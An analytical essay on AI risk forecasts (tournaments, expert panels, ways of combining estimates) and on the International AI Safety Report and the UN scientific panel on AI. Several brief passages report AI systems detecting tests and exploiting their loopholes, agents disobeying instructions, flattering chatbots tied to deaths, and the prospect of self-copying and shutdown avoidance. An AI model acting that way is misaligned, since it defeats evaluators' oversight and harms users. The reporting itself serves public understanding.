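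Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would combine to produce good predictions on which both groups agreed. The groups did not reach agreement in most risk categories, and they disagreed most about AI. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, while the AI experts' was 3 percent. Specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave 2 percent, and those who studied extinction in general gave 4.75 percent. After months of argument, neither group had moved far towards the other.

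The eightfold difference is uncertain because there were few AI experts. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the peer-reviewed version of their own survey that the 95 percent confidence interval for the median was 0.49 to 10 percent for the AI experts and 0.10 to 0.75 percent for the superforecasters.

Each group had a reasonable excuse for ignoring the other. The superforecasters could point out that specialists in a danger tend to overrate it, partly because people who think it is small rarely choose to study it. The experts could reply that a good record of forecasting elections is weak evidence that someone can forecast an unprecedented technology, especially if they know little about how it works.

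### How the near-term forecasts fared

Some of the tournament's forecasts were about what AI would be able to do within a few years, and by 2025 the institute could check them against what had happened. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which it published that September, found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. For four milestones that AI had reached, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the same figures. One milestone was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI systems achieved that July. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent.

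This result is embarrassing for the superforecasters, but it doesn't prove that the experts were better forecasters. Anyone who habitually gives high probabilities will look good on a list of things that happened. A fair comparison also has to include things that did not happen, and across all the questions that could be checked, Forecasting Research Institute researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. People who forecast the near future more accurately also did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of the long-run danger. The test was supposed to show whom to believe about extinction, but it could not settle that question.

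The record suggests that forecasters, including experts, have been too slow to expect new abilities. Researchers surveyed in 2023 thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, less than three years later. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which is a reason for more concern. But the chance of extinction also depends on whether very capable systems would turn against people and whether people could stop them, and a correct forecast about mathematics is weak evidence about either.

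### Putting sceptics and worried experts together

The tournament did not establish why the two sides disagreed. They might have lacked time to understand each other, or they might have expected different things over the next few years, in which case events would eventually settle the argument. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested these ideas by bringing together 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and summarised them in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

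The concerned participants were all experts on AI or other extinction risks. Their median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or something comparably terrible, was 20 percent. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and their median was 0.12 percent. Both groups spent many hours reading background material and talking to each other, but neither changed its mind much, so ignorance of the other side's case was not the main reason they disagreed.

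The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions answerable by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers asked participants how likely each answer to a crux was and what they would believe after learning it, then calculated how much closer the two groups could expect to be in 2030. Even the best cruxes were expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point.

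The two groups disagreed partly because they expected different things to happen after 2030. Their estimates were much closer for a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. Many sceptics thought terrible outcomes were possible but expected them to take far longer.

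Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) points to another difference, over the burden of proof. A sceptic may think that an extraordinary claim, such as that humanity will end within a lifetime, needs extraordinary evidence. A worried expert may think that building something more intelligent than people is so obviously dangerous that anyone who calls it safe should have to prove it. More data may not help people who disagree about who has to prove what. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, accordingly presents it as an exploration of the method's limits. The study also had only 22 participants, so the method has not been tested on a large scale.

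### A standing panel

In 2025 the institute set up a panel (LEAP) to answer new questions regularly for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first full report, describes monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the questions are about events that will happen soon enough for the institute to score the answers. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 experts in the second wave, held in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. This is a broader group than conference authors, and it includes people who study how technologies affect economies and governments.

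The median expert expected AI to matter by 2040 about as much as a "technology of the century", but experts differed widely on details. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such research, reports that a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81 percent or more, while another quarter put it at 30 percent or less.

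The panel has also had trouble with wording. *Introducing LEAP*, the launch announcement, said the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would outdo any human software engineer and invent new cures for cancer. But the panellists had been asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled that scenario. A panellist who was certain that progress would be slow could still answer 23 percent if they expected that share of the panel to judge it rapid. After readers complained, the institute corrected its report.

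In mid-2026, the panel's eighth wave repeated a question from the first wave about AI's effect on society by 2040. This was the first time a question had been repeated, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The repetition lets the institute see how much the panel's opinions have changed after a year of rapid progress, which is difficult with surveys that recruit new people each time.

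That spring the panel had also estimated the chance of an AI-caused disaster that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population. Journalists have begun to rely on the panel. A *Bloomberg* piece from September 2026, reported in Greek by insider.gr, calls the institute's polling the best attempt its writers know of to answer whether AI will kill everyone. They think it probably will not, but that the odds are worryingly high.

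### Combining forecasts that disagree

A government that wants one number from a divided panel has to choose how to combine the answers, and this choice can matter more than any single forecaster. Suppose five people estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 10 and 30 percent.

The median is the middle answer, 1 percent. The mean is the sum divided by five, 41.6 / 5, or about 8.3 percent. A third method is to average the odds. The odds of an event are its probability *p* divided by the probability that it does not happen, *p* / (1 − *p*), so a 10 percent chance means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. The geometric mean multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

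(0.001001 × 0.005025 × 0.010101 × 0.1111 × 0.4286)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0189

Odds *o* correspond to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*), which here is about 1.9 percent. The same five opinions therefore give 1, 1.9 or 8.3 percent, depending on the method.

The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried people. In this example, the two highest forecasts account for 96 percent of it, and removing the 30 percent forecast would lower it from 8.3 to 2.9 percent. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers. If the most sceptical forecaster said one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would drop from 1.9 to about 0.5 percent. A single answer of zero would make it zero. The median would stay at 1 percent in both cases, but it does not reflect how worried the most worried people are. They could raise their estimates from 10 and 30 percent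 to 90 and 99 percent without changing it.

The mean suits someone who thinks any of the five forecasters could be right and has no idea which, because it is the chance of disaster if one picks a forecaster at random and believes that person. The geometric mean treats the step from 0.1 to 1 percent as about as large as the step from 1 to 10 percent, which makes sense if forecasters tend to be wrong by some multiple. The median fairly summarises what a typical forecaster thinks.

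In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates argued that simple means are misleading where estimates range over several orders of magnitude. He broke an AI catastrophe into a series of steps, combined uncertain estimates for each and arrived at a best estimate of about 1.6 percent. He concluded that the true risk was more likely than not to be below 3 percent. When readers of the online version objected to his use of geometric means, he defended them as a default but agreed that there was also a reasonable case for simple means.

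A policymaker should first check whether the decision depends on how the five forecasts are combined. Suppose that a precaution would remove the danger completely and would cost 5 percent as much as the disaster. On a simple calculation of expected losses, it is worth taking if the probability of disaster is above 5 percent. The mean is above that threshold, and the other two numbers are below it. If the precaution cost only 0.5 percent as much, it would be worth taking on all three. Cheap precautions, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, may therefore be worthwhile whichever number is used. The case for an expensive one, such as halting development for years, may depend on which forecasters are right, which can't be calculated from the forecasts alone. The policymaker then needs to see all five forecasts, the reasons behind them and how the five people were chosen.

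### Should governments use such numbers at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not rely on these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three possible grounds for trusting a probability and find that none of them applies to extinction by AI.

One possible ground for a forecast is a record of similar events. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so forecasters must pick something to compare them with, and their estimates depend on which comparison they choose. Someone who looks at past inventions will find none that ended humanity, while someone who looks at the species that people have driven to extinction will be more worried. Another possible ground is a well-tested theory. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics,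 but no such laws describe how AI and society will develop.

That leaves personal judgement. A forecaster's good record can be a reason to trust it, but a record on ordinary questions is a poor test for very rare events. Distinguishing a forecaster who rightly says 1 in 1,000 from one who wrongly says 1 in 100 would require hundreds of comparable cases, and for extinction there are none. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that putting a number on such a guess makes speculation look like measurement. They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that would help under a wide range of risk estimates, including negligible ones.

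The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this trend would describe today's systems, while people worry about future ones. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate it.

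In one of several replies to the essay, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) argues that stating beliefs as probabilities makes people accountable, since others can check who has been right about AI progress. "20 percent by 2030" can be compared with other forecasts and eventually with events, whereas "there is a real danger" can mean almost anything. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, also thinks that probabilities should complement other tools, such as scenario planning. The tournament supports her argument on near-term questions, where it showed plainly that superforecasters had underestimated AI. It offers less support on extinction, because near-term accuracy did not correlate with any particular view of the long-run risk.

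Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, was harsher. The notes to Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuse the two of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief to be revised as evidence arrives. On this view, people can estimate the probability of extinction without a record of past extinctions, and anyone making a decision relies on a probability, stated or not. Grace makes a similar point more gently. She argues that a government relies on a guess about the future whether it regulates a technology or leaves it alone, and that the guesses of many well-informed people may be better than the unspoken guess of one official.

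They are right that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that rejects all the estimates and does nothing has in practice treated the risk as small. One reader of the original essay also pointed out that if the future is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary or would themselves add to the danger. But the need to act on some belief is not a reason to give a survey median much weight, because it doesn't make 5 percent a better estimate than 0.5 percent.

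Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger case against using any single extinction probability to justify a costly policy, because the estimates vary with the wording, the choice of respondents and the method of averaging, and no one can check them against outcomes. But their critics are more persuasive in arguing that the lack of a reliable number is no reason to relax. A large share of the people who know the technology think the risk is serious, and forecasters who thought otherwise have underestimated how soon AI would gain new abilities. That is enough to justify taking inexpensive precautions and funding better evidence. The sceptics and worried experts of 2023 agreed on some of the evidence they wanted, such as tests of whether a model can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

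## The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, at the first major international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union backed the idea of a summary of the evidence on AI risk. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to chair the work. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, and a winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. He had publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

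The resulting *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific assessment that recommends no policies, like the reports of the IPCC, the climate panel. The UK government drew on the IPCC's practice for the report's guiding principles, but departed from it on who controls the wording.

### Who has the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which contains the procedures for the first report, gives the chair the final decision on scope, writers and wording. Each participating government nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If members disagree, the chair and the secretariat look for a text that everyone can accept. If they fail, the chair decides. A member who still objects to the near-final version can add a dissent in a footnote or an appendix.

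A government can choose its panel member, criticise drafts and put an objection on record, but it cannot strike out a sentence. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. Without that step, Bengio's team can work faster and politicians have less chance to weaken the findings. But because no government has had to agree to the findings, a minister who dislikes them can easily ignore them.

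Some panel members are officials, and others are academics or work in business. Under the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership terms, they also promote the findings in their own countries. Ireland's member, Ciarán Seoighe of the funding agency Research Ireland, told Silicon Republic that he had acted as a conduit to Irish AI experts (*‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks*, 2025). Developers also comment on drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed both full editions, and OpenAI reviewed the second. The writers decide which comments to adopt.

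Britain has had more influence than other governments because it wrote the report's procedures and provides the secretariat. The secretariat's staff work at Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests AI models, and at Mila, a Montreal research institute that Bengio advises. Britain promised the scientists complete independence. In early 2025 it agreed to keep the secretariat until the report had a suitable long-term international home (UK government, 2025), and the staff were still at the same two institutes a year later.

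### Keeping up with the technology

Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim version, which Bengio (2024) presented as *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* at a summit in Seoul that May. They openly disagreed about how fast AI would progress. Some thought a slowdown by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. They attributed many of their disagreements about large-scale risks to different expectations about the speed of progress, what precautions society would take and how well those would work. Ireland's representative used the right to dissent to object that the general tone was "excessively negative", as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues report in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024).

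The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), by 96 experts, came out in January 2025 and was already partly out of date. Writing had finished on 5 December, before OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming, science and abstract reasoning. In a note added to the report, the chair wrote that one of these results was a breakthrough that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written. His information about o3 came from OpenAI, and there was none yet on how the model performed in real use.

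The team decided that yearly reports were too infrequent, so in October 2025 it issued an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) on capabilities and their implications for risk. The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), on safeguards and risk management, followed in November. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026.

### What the second edition found

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence published before December 2025. By then AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. Systems that answered expert-level science questions still made mistakes counting the objects in a picture.

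The evidence was strongest for harms that had already begun. Criminals were using AI for fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images, and both criminal and state-linked groups were using it in cyberattacks. It was not yet clear whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. The evidence on biological weapons was less direct. Several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It remained unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and doing the laboratory work would still stop people.

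The experts relied mostly on laboratory studies, modelling and theory to assess loss of control. They concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. Bengio told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio*, that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year and that efforts to reduce the risks were falling behind. Twelve companies had published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks, but few outsiders had checked whether the companies followed them.

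For the years to 2030, the team used forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The scenarios range from stagnation to faster progress than before. The experts considered a slowdown, steady improvement and a dramatic acceleration all plausible, and did not choose between the scenarios.

### The evaluation gap

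Much of what people know about a new model comes from tests that developers or outside evaluators run before its release. These tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous the model will be in the real world, a problem Bengio and his colleagues call the "evaluation gap".

A test can make a model look more capable than it is. The questions may have leaked into the model's training data, or they may cover a narrow set of tasks, as BetaKit explains in *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*. A model can pass a law exam by answering well-defined questions with known answers, but a lawyer also has to deal with missing documents, unfamiliar software and clients who leave things out.

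A test can also make a model look safer than it is. By 2026 models could more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model behaves well because it has detected a test, evaluators may not discover a dangerous ability until after release. This error is more worrying for risk assessment than a test that overstates every model's ability. Evaluators can correct the overstatement by making the test harder, but adding more questions of the same kind will not show them how a model behaves when it does not detect a test.

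### The evidence dilemma

AI abilities change within months, while evidence about their effects on society takes much longer to collect. Bengio and his colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". If a government acts early, on weak evidence, it may adopt ineffective or harmful rules that can be hard to remove. If it waits for conclusive evidence, serious harm may come first.

One early rule, adopted in the United States under President Biden, required developers to report safety test results for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Officials chose computing power because they could measure it before anyone knew what a model could do. Researchers have disagreed about such thresholds ever since, so a government that had waited for them to agree would still have no rule. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes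 the disagreement: some researchers defend the thresholds if governments apply them well, some think computing power is a poor guide to danger, and others would use it only together with better measures.

The dilemma has become a common way to describe the problem. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, used similar terms in its first report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The evaluation gap makes the dilemma worse, because a government that waits for more test results may still not be much surer of the risk.

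### How much evidence is enough?

Two writers of the safety report disagree on what governments should do about this. One is Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments which set too high a standard of proof will systematically neglect some risks. They point out that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s also called for policy based on evidence, which helped to delay regulation and protect the industries. They want AI regulation to aim first at producing evidence, and list 15 goals that would help governments to identify, study and debate the risks. They found that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States all had substantial room to do more.

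Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University puts more weight on getting the science right first. With Fei-Fei Li, Arvind Narayanan and others, he called in the journal Science for AI policy based on science and evidence. He wants policymakers to prioritise expert agreement and rigorous evidence, meaning evidence from transparent, replicable and sound methods. He accepts that both often come slowly, and that governments have made important policy without consulting scientists. He therefore argues for pursuing both aggressively, so that governments can choose technically feasible measures supported by research.

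Almost everyone in this debate can claim to favour evidence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to American agencies on AI policy, notes that two administrations with sharply different views of regulation both told officials to base policy on evidence. People disagree about what to do while evidence is limited. Casper and his colleagues have the better argument about rules that require disclosure. Developers hold much of the relevant evidence, so if regulators must prove a danger before they can demand information, a company can avoid regulation by keeping quiet. A duty to report incidents or disclose test results should therefore need little prior proof. Bommasani's caution has more force for rules that forbid a product or fix a technical standard, since a mistake there does more harm and is harder to undo.

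### Who used the report

The safety report has been tied to a series of summits whose hosts have become less interested in safety. The first full edition was meant to inform the Paris summit of February 2025, where the American vice president, J.D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The second was meant for the Delhi summit a year later, where discussion shifted towards spreading and adopting AI, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026).

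The United States did not endorse the 2026 edition. An official from its Department of Commerce had sat on the panel for the interim report and the first full edition. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to add their country's name to it. The department did not respond when a journalist asked why. The 2026 panel had nominees from 29 countries, including China, and from the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The usual figure of "more than 30" is correct only if it includes the three organisations.

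The refusal did not stop publication or change the science, but it matters for what happens next, because many of the leading developers are American and the US government is best placed to act on the findings. The US still joined 85 other countries in a declaration at Delhi calling for secure and trustworthy AI, though the declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).

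The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* page summarises the report for Australian readers, and Daystar University in Kenya hosted a launch, which The Standard covered in *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. This suggests that people read the report, but it doesn't show that any government changed a policy because of it.

### Complaints about topics and authors

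Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, Pouget and her co-authors aimed their main criticisms at the interim version of the report. It covered only general-purpose AI, leaving out facial recognition and the algorithms that choose what people see online, which already affect many lives. It dealt with risks rather than benefits, which many countries care about as much or more. Most of the few dozen countries involved were rich, and Britain alone had set the procedures. The report also had to rely on published sources and could not take in company secrets, classified information or the views of the public.

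The second edition is narrower still. Bengio and his colleagues limited it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first had covered. They reasoned that a careful review is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN panel would deal with the broader concerns. That division of labour is sensible, but it meant dropping the first edition's section on market concentration, although Bengio told Transformer that people pay too little attention to the use of AI to create monopolies or entrench politicians in power.

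Another objection is that the chair chooses the writers, and Bengio is known for his views on the subject. Several writers of the second edition work for AI safety organisations, such as Apollo Research and Forethought. But the team also includes Sayash Kapoor, and its senior advisers include Narayanan, both of whom reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy. Their presence makes it harder to dismiss the report as the work of one camp. The selection still depends on one person's fairness, though, because the next chair could choose differently under the same rules.

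### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could fix all these faults, because the remedies conflict. Including more countries slows the work. Adding topics wins wider support but gives governments more to disagree about. Requiring peer-reviewed research protects quality but excludes the newest information, much of which belongs to companies.

They proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, covering the benefits of AI as well as its risks. Governments would be closely involved in drafting it, as they are at the IPCC. It would be slow, but should win more support from governments. Independent scientists would write the other report every year, on the risks of advanced AI alone. It would resemble Bengio's report, but would involve more countries, draw on a wider range of sources and have a permanent host institution.

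The proposal names three possible hosts for the scientists' report, each with a drawback:

- The network of government AI safety institutes was the natural successor, but its own future was uncertain.
- The OECD had experience of similar work, but many countries are not members.
- The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, carried less political baggage but had weaker funding.

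The two teams would share some advisers and attend each other's meetings, but would stay separate enough that the slower process didn't delay the faster one. In the terms Cash and colleagues use for scientific advice, the yearly report would be designed mainly for credibility and relevance, and the UN's for legitimacy.

Pouget and colleagues also warned the UN against a purely technical panel led by scientists, saying it might dilute the material on risk without gaining the support that comes from involving governments. There are now two international assessments, and Bengio has a leading role in both. That should make coordination easy, but it gives doubters less reason to treat agreement between the assessments as independent confirmation.

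### A conference as the voice of science

Bommasani separates producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about it. Researchers produce the evidence, and he considers Bengio's report the best example of summarising it. In his view, the report can record where experts already agree, but it has no process for bringing experts who disagree to a common view. He wants NeurIPS, the largest gathering of AI researchers, to provide one.

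NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, and Bommasani argues that no other body could speak for the field with as much authority. He suggests testing the idea in modest ways. A standing group could work on disputed questions all year, the conference could invite papers intended to build agreement, and organisers could hold debates and survey members before and after the event. He would start with technical questions, such as which evaluations measure what they are meant to, and what governments should use instead of computing power to decide which models to regulate.

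Bommasani expects many researchers to object that politics is none of the conference's business. He replies that NeurIPS already publishes work on AI policy and that its scope has always grown. He expects others to think the field is too divided. He points out that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first, and that people who disagree about the size of a risk can still agree on how to measure it.

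The conference's ties to industry are a more serious problem. Bommasani acknowledges that companies fund much of it and that their employees are prominent in its leadership, but thinks rules like those for reviewing papers could manage the conflict of interest. Those rules keep a reviewer from judging a friend's paper, but they would do little about a conference that depends on the companies whose products it was judging. He also concedes that the IPCC's search for consensus can lead it to neglect extreme possibilities, and AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

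His choice of topics partly avoids this problem. AI researchers are well qualified to judge whether a test is sound, and regulators badly need to know. If NeurIPS also assessed the chance of catastrophe, the people building AI would again be judging their own field, as they did in the AAAI panel of 2008–09, but with far more money at stake.

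## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Governments appoint its 40 members, but its founding resolution gives them no role in approving the panel's reports. The panel published its first report less than four months after its first meeting. Pouget and colleagues had expected a UN assessment of AI to be slow, with governments closely involved in the drafting.

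### How governments created it

The idea for the panel came from an advisory body that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, launched in 2023. According to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, the body's members spent nearly a year mapping gaps in the international debate about AI. They concluded that the debate needed a scientific account of the facts. Governments agreed in September 2024 to set up a panel, and the General Assembly adopted its terms without a vote in August 2025.

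Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025), the panel summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its mandate excludes military uses. It publishes one report a year, which should be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. It also publishes shorter "thematic briefs" when it sees a need. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

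Governments had argued about how much influence to keep for themselves. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could give administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating the experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, which does not specify who writes the panel's rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, an assembly of all member states decides their rules of procedure, including the conflict-of-interest policy.

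Guterres then held an open call. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and he proposed a single list of 40 people from 37 countries. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

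The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, accused the UN of overreach and said that it should not dictate how AI is governed. She said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and she objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* also records her argument that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.

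The charge of overreach is weak against the panel, which can only write reports. The complaint about selection is stronger, because governments voted on the whole list at once. Ukraine objected to one member, a Russian expert whom its delegate accused of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. It could register the objection only by abstaining on all 40 members. Britain voted for the list but urged the new members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling differences of opinion.

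### Members, money and staff

The members chose Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from universities, business, civil society and government, whose expertise ranges from building AI systems to ethics.

Governments agreed far more readily on preventing technology companies from influencing the panel than on preventing their own influence. Yet Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names one member who works for Google DeepMind and another who works for Microsoft, and Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. The four cannot outvote the other 36 members, and they probably know things about AI development that academics do not. But they may have to assess evidence about their employers' products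 or a competitor's, so the panel needs a rule about when a member should stand aside.

The resolution provided no new budget. It told the Secretary-General to support the panel from existing resources and invited donations, which the UN must make public. At a press conference, a journalist reminded Guterres that the UN was talking about running out of money by July. He answered that he had no doubt somebody would fund something of such global interest. The eventual donors were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy built on the fortune of eBay's founder.

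Member states also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself, whose agencies compete for donations and for control of AI policy. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred one staffed from many agencies. That office coordinates the work anyway, though other agencies contribute. As a partial safeguard, the three people who help with drafting and editing answer to the panel on content.

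### The preliminary report

The UN panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* on 1 July 2026. It covers more ground than Bengio's other report, with chapters on the science of AI; its uses in health, education and farming; economics, security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and children; and governance.

Much of the material on risk concerns harm that has already begun. The panel describes fake sexual images and cyberattacks, which Bengio's other report also covers. It also describes chatbots that flatter users and confirm whatever they believe, and connects these chatbots with several deaths. Experiments have also found that AI can be just as persuasive with false claims as with true ones.

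On future risks, the panel finds that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems and no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It notes growing evidence that some agents already disobey them. The panel also finds that AI is reducing the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that scientists poorly understand how much this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. It gives no probability for a catastrophe.

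The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured. Putting a person at the end of an automated process, or at every step, does not by itself improve the results. The panel would rather assign people to tasks that involve ethical judgement or great uncertainty, or that no machine can yet check.

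The sharpest passage is about developers testing their own models. Companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The drug and aviation industries have rigorous independent assessment, but without an equivalent for AI, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel adds that some methods of looking for deception inside a model require access to its internal workings, so outsiders can use them on a closed model only if the developer gives them access. It also warns that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

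At the launch, Guterres advised governments, "Do not wait", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Five days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution had created. A press release from the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced that the panel would present its findings there and that more than 30 members would attend.

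The report was used only for discussion in Geneva, because the Dialogue was not designed to make decisions. The resolution provides for a presentation of the panel's findings, debates and a closing summary by the co-chairs. Governments are due to seek common priorities only after the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, to prepare for a wider review of the UN's digital policy. At that review they may decide whether the panel continues. Its members therefore have some reason to keep governments satisfied, even though no government can edit their reports.

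### How the panel reaches its conclusions

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), at Umeå University in Sweden, published the most detailed criticism the day after the Geneva meeting, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Virginia Dignum had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she was not opposed to the idea.

Tucker and colleagues object that the panel has not explained how it settles disagreements. Its mandate is to record where scientists disagree as well as where they agree, but the report presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that no member need endorse every point. Readers cannot tell whether two members or twenty had doubts about the finding on biological weapons, or why. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its method, set out competing views and show how strong the evidence is for each. This is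 their best point, and it is easy to act on. Members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel can already put a dissent in a footnote.

Critics also complain that the panel warns about developers testing their own models but then relies on developers' evidence. This complaint is partly fair. For instance, the panel's account of how Anthropic's Mythos model found old software flaws draws on Anthropic's own announcement. But another of the critics' examples, an estimate of how quickly the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling, comes from the nonprofit METR. Anyone assessing frontier models has to use some company data, but the panel could mark which findings rely only on a developer's claims.

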